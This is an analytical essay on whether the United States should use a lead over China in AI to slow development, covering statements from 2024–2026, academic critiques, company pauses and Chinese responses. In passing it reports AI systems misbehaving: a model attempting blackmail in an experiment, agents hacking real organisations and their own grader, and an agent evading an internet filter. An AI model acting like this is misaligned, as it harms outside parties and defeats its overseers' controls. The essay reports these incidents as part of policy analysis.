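Anthropic's message to Congress had also changed by June 2025, when co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because America also had to get safety right. He wanted stronger export controls, more government testing, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies and 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. Clark took the risks seriously and described an experiment in which Anthropic's own model tried to blackmail an executive. But he didn't repeat Amodei's suggestion that the country might use part of its lead to slow down.

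| Text | What the lead is for | How large | When slowing begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Military dominance, and time for safety work | About two years | At "critical moments" that he doesn't define |
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Military superiority, and a bargain that rivals will accept | "Clear", perhaps temporary | Not stated |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | National security, safe AI and influence over norms | Not stated | Not stated |
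| The commission, November 2024 | Acquiring AGI first | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Keeping powerful AI to the United States and its allies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | Prosperity, security and human flourishing | "Dominance" | Not stated |
| Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk, February 2025 | Time for safety work, and staying ahead of authoritarian states | About two years | Once the lead exists, for perhaps six months |
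| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Economic opportunity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clark, June 2025 | Making sure that democracies build powerful AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Economic and military advantage | "Unchallenged" | Not stated |

Only two of the ten contain a slowing clause, and both come from people outside government.

### How leading to slow becomes leading to win

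Some people want the United States to lead in AI so that it can slow down when AI becomes dangerous. Others want to lead in order to win, have no plan to slow down, and see any month given up as a loss. Until the lead exists, both groups will ask for much the same things, including more power stations, better-guarded laboratories and faster government adoption of AI. A politician who cares only about winning can therefore support most of what Anthropic wants, and nobody will discover the disagreement until it is time to slow down. This creates a commitment problem within the United States, in addition to the one between the United States and China.

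The aims of widening America's lead and spreading its technology conflicted in practice over chip sales to China. Amodei wanted to ban sales there of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules, because a wider gap would give America more time. About a week before the Action Plan appeared, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to let it resume those sales. A government that defines winning partly as having the world run on American technology has a reason to sell, even if the buyer catches up a little faster.

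*Against Aschenbrenner* offers another explanation for the slide. It argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous rivalry it claims to describe, because people who see a technology as a matter of national survival turn to military force and deterrence. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments repeatedly treated threats to all of humanity as threats to their own nation, and so failed to eliminate them. If that is right, officials who accept Aschenbrenner's argument that the country's survival depends on winning will remember it, but will likely forget his argument for a six-month delay. The official texts of 2025 fit this account, although Trump and Vance would probably have wanted to win the race whatever Aschenbrenner had written.

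Clark testified that companies might be able to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He also said that on some of Anthropic's security tests, the version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025 was about six months behind the American frontier, which puts it at the American level of late 2024. For the calendar lag to be two years in December 2026, Chinese companies would still have had to be at that level, after making almost no progress for 18 months. If Amodei's two years meant catch-up time, and catch-up time is double the lag as in Gan's example, a lag of one year would have been enough. Chinese companies would then have had to make about a year's progress in those 18 months. Most estimates for 2026 put the actual lag at four to nine months.

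On Anthropic's forecasts, the lead that would have justified slowing was unlikely to exist when slowing mattered most. A six-month delay would use up a six-month lead. A government that strictly follows the rule of slowing only from a secure lead should then keep racing, as would a government that only wants to win.

### The case for a margin

The best argument for slowing AI only from a secure lead is that the leader can slow down without trusting anyone. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty between evenly matched rivals is "fanciful" because breaking it would be too tempting. By his reasoning, governments that understood AI well enough to want a treaty would also see why they couldn't rely on one. When America and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. But a country that secretly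 restarted its AI programme might gain a decisive advantage within months.

A secure lead would also make domestic regulation easier. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called the common objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". But he pointed out that one American law can bind every American company, whereas nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. If the United States were far enough ahead, Congress could require months of safety work without Beijing's cooperation, and the objection would mostly no longer apply.

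A secure lead also gives the leader leverage, because a rival that can't win has less reason to keep spending on the race and more reason to accept a share of the benefits, as in Stafford and Trager's model. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. Amodei makes a similar comparison to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of the 1950s.

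The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a weaker precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan than it looks. In the treaty, two rivals with large arsenals agreed to restrain everybody else. The Soviet Union helped write it and joined as a recognised nuclear power, and China stayed out until 1992, long after it had its own bombs. Aschenbrenner's plan would require China to accept the position of the countries without bombs.

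The arguments about trust and about regulation don't depend on that precedent. A leader could use them even if it never offered its rival a deal.

### Objections to the strategy

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei within days. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he called the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He mainly objects that nobody knows how to control AGI and that companies are likely to build it before anyone finds out. If so, whichever country finishes first will lose control along with everyone else, which is why Tegmark calls it a suicide race. He proposes that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies and develop only AI that people can control, which could still bring most of the benefits.

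Under Tegmark's proposal, each government would hold back in its own interest, so its restraint would not depend on a rival slowing or on having a secure lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that happens when both states fear catastrophe enough to pause regardless of what the other does. The proposal would fail if either government thought the risk was modest.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, released in the winter of 2024–25, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rational rival would then have a strong motive to attack before it lost, and both sides would cut corners and risk losing control of their AI. Even a successful race could give the winning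 government so much power that it endangered democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer a mutual halt to a race. They see the problem as one of trust, in which each side will hold back if it is confident that the other is doing so, and they therefore put their hopes in verification.

The argument applies especially to Aschenbrenner, because he accepts nearly all of its premises. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", but he doesn't think governments can escape the race by agreement.

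In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely, partly by destabilising nuclear deterrence and by giving safety researchers less chance to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, a country would give up much less by cooperating than supporters of a race suppose. They argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

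Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question it, so a critic can't fully endorse both papers. But an advocate of racing still has to answer one or the other.

### What defenders can say

A defender can reply to Tegmark that a lead is supposed to provide time for research into control. Whether that works depends on how long the research takes. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably take more than a year. If so, Amodei's six months would be too short, but a country with a real two-year lead could choose to use more than six months of it.

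A defender can reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that a country can lead without racing. It can hold its rival back with export controls and protect its own laboratories from spies, then use the extra time for safety. This is a good answer in principle, but it defends a more cautious strategy than Amodei and Clark proposed. Amodei's entente involves "scaling quickly", and Clark asked Congress for a huge expansion of electricity supply in order to win.

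Export controls also do little to address Katzke and Futerman's worry about preventive action, because they weaken the follower before the leader has shown any restraint. Defenders can still cite the reasons to doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over its data centres.

Amodei's position on cooperation is closer to Katzke and Futerman's than it seems. He told ChinaTalk that America should try to work with China, and that treaties might make things 10% safer. He was sceptical because he had heard second-hand that Chinese officials had shown little interest in earlier American approaches on AI safety. But he thought really compelling evidence that AI threatened every country might change that. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task". If such evidence can make two rivals stop together, as Amodei allows, then his main disagreement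 with Katzke and Futerman is over whether governments will be convinced in time. A government that has publicly committed itself to winning will find it harder to persuade a rival that it now accepts the evidence.

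## What governments and companies did in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Neither company waited for a rival to pause too. The American government refused to slow AI down but agreed to talk to China about the risks.

| Event | When would the actor slow? | Did a lead come into it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
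| Anthropic's revised scaling policy, February | If it had a significant lead over competitors | Yes, as the condition for pausing | It later paused some work for another reason |
| Anthropic's *2028* paper, May | Not stated | Yes, it wanted 12–24 months | No slowdown |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | After its agents broke their limits | No | Some training stopped for two weeks, then more work stopped |
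| Anthropic's pause, August | After its models broke into three organisations | No | Some training stopped for several weeks |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Now, but by no more than the American lead | Yes, as a limit | Rivals endorsed it, and OpenAI copied one step |
| Trump's reply, September | He refused to slow | Yes, as a reason to keep going | No limit on pace |
| US–China agreement, 25 September | Not stated | No | A dialogue and an incident channel |
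| White House accord, 29 September | Not stated | No | Voluntary promises about oversight |
| Anthropic's new steps, November | At once, whatever rivals did | Not as a condition | A 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay |

### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for handling models that may be dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

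This applies the lead condition to a company, and the competitor could be American. Suppose Anthropic found that its safeguards were too weak for a model it was training, and OpenAI was a month behind. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop. Under the new policy, it could argue that a month wasn't a significant lead and continue training. If several closely matched companies all adopted this rule, none would pause.

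There is a reasonable case for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may just lose its customers to a less careful one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei gave a more general reason for revising such rules. He wrote that if a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, it may spend 95% of its effort on ones that matter very little and miss some of the biggest risks.

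If a company can easily improve a promise, it can also easily weaken it. Anthropic dropped its pledge about two and a half years after adopting the policy, though it has a stronger reputation for caution than most of its competitors. If the Chinese government questioned whether the United States would slow down after extending its lead, it could fairly cite this example.

### Asking for a longer lead

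In its May paper, Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. By this reasoning, a longer lead improves safety even if nobody promises to slow down. In the company's preferred scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the "breathing room" to write rules for AI. The lead also attracts allies and talented researchers, who help to extend it. These benefits will make it hard for the leader to decide that its lead is large enough to slow down.

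In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. He repeated his entente strategy's call for a coalition of democracies that would keep chips from outsiders. He also wanted the American government to be able to block dangerous models, much as the aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. This power could delay a particular model, but he wasn't yet asking for slower progress in general.

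### Pausing after an accident

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

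In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It later shelved a model planned for October release because the model didn't reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in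 internal tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic acted on a third kind of condition, slowing down when something went wrong and continuing once it seemed fixed. This didn't require competitors to slow down too, and they didn't. Anthropic launched a new model two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced one on 30 September.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that a competitor will never slow unless its rivals do. They also came when many people thought America's lead was shrinking, because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. If the companies had been deciding mainly on the size of the lead, they should have been less willing to pause that summer.

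However, the companies gave up little by pausing. Two weeks is less than a tenth of a six-month lead, and the August pauses covered only part of each company's work. A company could also do other research during a pause. So the pauses don't show what either company would do if safety required it to stop everything for a year.

Pausing after an accident can't prevent that accident, and a first accident with a more capable system could be far worse. A rival can also learn little about a state's intentions from such a pause. A government that planned to dominate its rival would still want AI that obeyed orders, so it would have the same reason to stop and repair a system that didn't. A Chinese official could conclude from the pauses that American companies are careful, yet remain just as worried about what the United States might do with AI that works.

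### Slowing by as much as the lead allows

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers. His argument didn't depend on America having increased its lead.

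Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law prevented such agreements. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing progress didn't mean halting training.

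In February 2025, he had suggested gaining a two-year lead and then using six months of it for safety. Now he wanted to start slowing with the lead America already had, while keeping the slowdown shorter than that lead. Under this approach, a country that is six months ahead can use nearly all of that lead to slow down, whereas it couldn't slow down at all if it had to wait for a secure lead and regarded 12 months as secure.

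America's present lead is too short for the delay Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months, about half of Amodei's shorter figure. A longer slowdown may be possible, since the leader in Gan's example could halt for 12 months before the follower caught up.

The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or from China slowing too, and Amodei wants to pursue both. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him as expecting tighter restrictions on China to widen the lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". But he expects dangerous swarms within a year, which means much of the extra lead might come too late.

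### What Amodei offers China

In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that he was open to a verified mutual slowdown with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, his September essay describes four levels of coordination with Beijing, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. In the essay, America can slow by itself up to the size of its lead, and can slow further if China joins in.

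The two parts of the plan may conflict. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It compares his plan to "Subversion" in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader pauses and the follower races. In that model, the follower stops racing if it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but cutting off its chips gives it no reason to stop. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

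That criticism is fair within the model, but Amodei can answer that he doesn't need China to match the first stage of the slowdown, so he loses little if restrictions annoy Beijing in the meantime. He does need China to match the later stages, though, and the restrictions would take effect before then.

A slowdown would also be hard to verify. Amodei suggests a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, which may be why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but China would have to let them in.

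Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but worries, like other critics, that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He also notices a contradiction between Amodei's writing on safety, where he fears AI escaping human control, and his writing on China, where he assumes AI will do what governments tell it.

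In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with the summer of 2026, when American companies' agents broke into real organisations. Amodei wrote in the same essay that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so he clearly doesn't think American companies have solved the problem. Chinese companies may well be less careful, but the comparison would persuade more people in Beijing if American companies had a better record.

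### Rivals respond to a leader that wants to slow

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. Sam Altman said slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Others were suspicious because Anthropic was doing so well. A company in first place can gain from a rule that slows everyone, even if its chief executive sincerely fears disaster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he didn't think the industry should regulate itself. Soviet officials made a similar complaint in 1964, when Johnson proposed a freeze that would have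 kept America ahead.

What the other companies did is better evidence than praise for the essay. Anthropic acted first without requiring anything in return, and OpenAI then promised to let in evaluators too. Osgood had recommended much the same approach for the superpowers. This was the clearest case of reciprocity between leading AI companies in 2026, although the step concerned openness and didn't slow either company down.

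The promise was also hard to keep in full. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the evaluators haven't received all the access an employee would have, because even well-meaning companies want to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control, where inspectors with enough access to verify a promise could also see things the other side needed to keep secret. Two governments preparing for a possible war would have much more to hide than two companies in San Francisco.

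### Anthropic slows itself a little

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law that would make companies wait, initially for 60–90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. He also announced several steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law or for its competitors. It would adopt a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and it delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks.

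In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much these measures would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, and his figures come from its forecasting model, which he considers very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
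| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Based on Lifland's model, the six-week delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, or perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's other research continued while the training run waited. Someone judging a rival's restraint from outside could easily give the delay too much credit because it is longer than the 14-day waiting period.

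Even the longer waiting period would probably be shorter than America's lead. If China is 6–7 months behind and doesn't slow, a delay of 3.5–5 months would leave America 1–3.5 months ahead. A government willing to give up part of its lead could therefore pass Amodei's law now. One that wanted to be 12 months ahead first would have to wait, although the law might be most useful during that wait.

Amodei still described pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. thezvi doubts that China would advance the frontier very fast if America stopped, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would still oppose it, China can't be his main reason. Amodei's other two reasons were that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer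 believed that AI could be built safely.

Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for China to do the same. This would buy time and show China that America was serious. The two governments would then negotiate a joint slowdown, which would apply the reciprocal condition. If China insisted on racing, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, which is similar to the lead condition.

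Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and seems to expect that democracies could achieve most of that reduction by themselves. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead allows.

### Trump says no

Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason to keep going, saying the country had to keep that advantage, according to Kumari. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter".

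This should discourage anyone who expected a lead to make a government more careful, but it isn't a fair test of the lead condition, because Trump never accepted that condition and may not see much danger. A lead can make it safer to slow down, but it doesn't give a president who regards the danger as a hoax any reason to do so.

The Trump administration also didn't make America's lead as large as it could have. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that it had held back from tougher action against chip smuggling in South-East Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies that systematically copied American models. China could respond by restricting the rare earths that America needs for missiles and drones, which it was supplying under a truce in return for lower tariffs. A government with many other interests may treat AI as something to bargain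 with, even while it says that winning is all that matters. That makes it harder to predict when, or whether, it would decide that its lead was secure.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee AI. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of the three promises limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord can't be enforced in court. It could still make a later slowdown easier to check if the auditors get enough access and stay independent.

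### A telephone line to Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone".

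The White House didn't make clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. If a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face attack escaped from an American data centre and broke into Chinese banks, Beijing might think the United States had attacked deliberately. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But if each government could decide what was serious enough to report, an embarrassed one might say nothing until the other had already drawn its own conclusion.

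The agreement doesn't require either country to slow down, let in inspectors or say how large a lead it wants. Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, two months before they banned most nuclear tests, but they didn't limit their missiles until 1972. So a hotline can come before real restraint without doing much to cause it. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the new channel but still urged the United States to maintain its export controls. When Lifland replied to him on 1 December, the two governments still had not negotiated a joint slowdown.

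### How far companies resemble states

American companies compete under one legal system, but as Amodei pointed out in 2025, nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. The law can also make it harder for companies to slow down together, since competitors that agree to limit their progress may break competition rules, while two governments can agree on a slower pace without anyone's permission.

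Companies also have more to gain from each other's success than rival states do. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a disaster at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them. Employees also take their standards with them when they change companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. China and the United States compete for researchers too, but a Chinese engineer can't pressure the People's Liberation Army by turning down a job there.

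Slowing down is in one respect harder for a company than for a country, because a company that stops may lose customers within days to a competitor in the same city. ChinaTalk argues that if all the American companies slowed together, the revenue they lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. A national rule would therefore protect each company from its most threatening competitors, which are other American companies.

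Falling behind is much worse for a state than for a company, though. OpenAI could pause in August, release its flagship model in September and remain one of the leaders. If it had fallen behind, it could have tried again with its next model. A government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others can't count on another chance. It also has to plan for years of rivalry, while the companies' longest pauses with a known end lasted weeks.

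The companies' conduct is therefore better evidence about what can start a slowdown than about how long one can last. Two competitors stopped some of their work because of a frightening accident, without either having a promise that the other would stop too. A government might react similarly if its own AI did something alarming enough, and it could force every company in the country to stop. But it would probably let them resume sooner if it suspected that its rival had carried on.

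## How Beijing has read and answered American claims to a lead

No American president has offered to slow AI development, either if China does or once the United States is far enough ahead. Chinese officials have instead reacted to American warnings about risk, to chip controls, and to company executives who want both a slowdown and a longer lead. Their reactions give some idea of how Beijing might respond to a formal offer, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese state-run newspapers or from Americans repeating what Chinese officials told them.

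### The talks in Geneva

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese officials quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

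Jake Sullivan told the newspaper in 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Limits that bind both sides equally might be acceptable to a government that suspects a trap, but one that doesn't see the danger needs evidence of it before better terms will help much.

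Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different path. The Los Angeles Times also describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets, as when China joined the World Trade Organization. If the talks fit that pattern, China's complaints in Geneva about export controls may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

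In November 2024 Biden and Xi both agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025), China had refused two months earlier to sign a non-binding statement on military AI in Seoul, and a year after the nuclear agreement the two governments still hadn't held a second meeting on AI. Beijing wasn't solely responsible for the lack of a second meeting, since Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest.

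Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed this in the spring of 2026. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A supporter of the lead condition could say that China became more willing to talk once it saw how far behind it was. But Mythos also showed both governments what a dangerous AI could do to their computer networks, which would be a reason to talk even if neither had a lead. The emergency channel they were discussing also wouldn't require either country to slow down.

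### Reactions to the call for a slowdown

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the American executives' support for slowing a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The editorial, summarised in the Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, compared the executives' plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and argued that Washington was turning to software restrictions because its chip curbs had failed.

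Experts interviewed by Global Times went further in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), arguing that the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming edge.

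Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) looked for motives in the companies' finances. Anthropic's plans to go public had come out the day before Amodei's essay, and the company had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, expected audits and safety tests to slow newcomers more than established companies, which can afford them more easily.

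Some of this is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused part of their work that summer, so Ma's claim that no company would slow down was already doubtful. A company that slows its research also still needs chips to serve customers and study safety, so buying them doesn't prove it is insincere. But Global Times has good reason to say the plan would keep America ahead, since Amodei wrote that he wanted it to. The experts pay much less attention to how the two American positions differ on the danger itself. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would be safer with an American rival that slowed down than with one that didn't, even if America stayed ahead in both cases.

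The Foreign Ministry was more careful. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that Guo was answering a question about the supposed Chinese threat and took no position on any particular way of pacing AI. Beijing has therefore not rejected a mutual slowdown, but Guo didn't use the question to invite one either.

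### "Already being slowed"

Selina Xu, who leads research on China and AI policy in Eric Schmidt's office, has heard Chinese policymakers say that the United States is already slowing them down. In *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura*, published by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre, she says China believes American chip controls have forced it to slow down.

If Beijing sees it this way, even a reciprocal pause would be hard to negotiate. Chinese officials could argue that their country has already slowed and that it is America's turn. Americans would reply that restraint has to be deliberate, and that Chinese companies are going as fast as their chips allow. Each side could sincerely believe that the other was demanding a concession and offering nothing in return.

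China might then want looser chip controls in exchange for a pause, but with more chips it could catch up sooner, as in Gan's model, so it would be harder for America to pause without losing its lead. Before the September summit, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia told readers to expect a few "toothless" clauses on managing risk and no American concessions on technology, according to Asia Times. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which is close to what Chen predicted.

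### Minerals and chips

China's controls on critical minerals are its clearest reply to American policy. In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The following April, it restricted several rare earths within days of Trump's tariff announcement. China had reportedly used this method before, withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over the same islands that Cebul and colleagues used in their survey. Beijing could still have restricted mineral exports if Washington had never imposed chip controls, but it would have had fewer occasions to do so.

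Minerals also make China stronger than its position in AI suggests. The Trump administration held back from some tougher measures partly because it feared losing mineral supplies. Still, on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

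The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the rule contradicted understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, thought the rule came when it did because of the controversy around Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. If Doshi is right, American policy towards China's AI changed in November because of events inside the United States, which would give Beijing another reason to doubt that an American promise of restraint would last, whoever made it.

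China's effort to make its own chips began before Washington's first broad restrictions on AI chips. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a 2018 speech, four years before those restrictions, in which Xi called for Chinese sovereignty over key technologies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), China's 2017 national AI plan built on a large system of state venture funding. Chinese companies' share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% to 48% in one year.

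Chinese companies were less keen on self-reliance than their government. In January 2026 AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said that China had only a slim chance of catching up with America, and blamed the lack of chips. One analyst suspected that they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Huawei would probably have had fewer customers if Chinese companies could have relied on Nvidia for chips.

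The controls therefore seem to have sped up a policy that China already had, and may have made it permanent. When Washington allowed H200 sales that month, Beijing told companies to hold off on buying. Researchers at Fudan University regard such selective approvals as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power. A buyer who thinks the supplier may stop selling at any time has good reason to build a replacement. If a leader uses controls to lengthen its lead, lifting them later might not undo its rival's response.

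### Open models and Alibaba's plans

Global Times presents open-weight models as China's answer to American barriers, and reports that they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026. The chip controls do make such models more attractive to Chinese companies, because outside developers improve the models at their own expense and the companies get more out of limited computing power.

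But Chinese companies would have had reasons to release open models anyway. The scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the competition between American and Chinese AI to be decided in third countries, and wants China to win them over with open models and low prices. Some Chinese companies are now keeping their best models closed, which suggests that openness is partly a tactic for companies that are behind. Open releases would also complicate a pause, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

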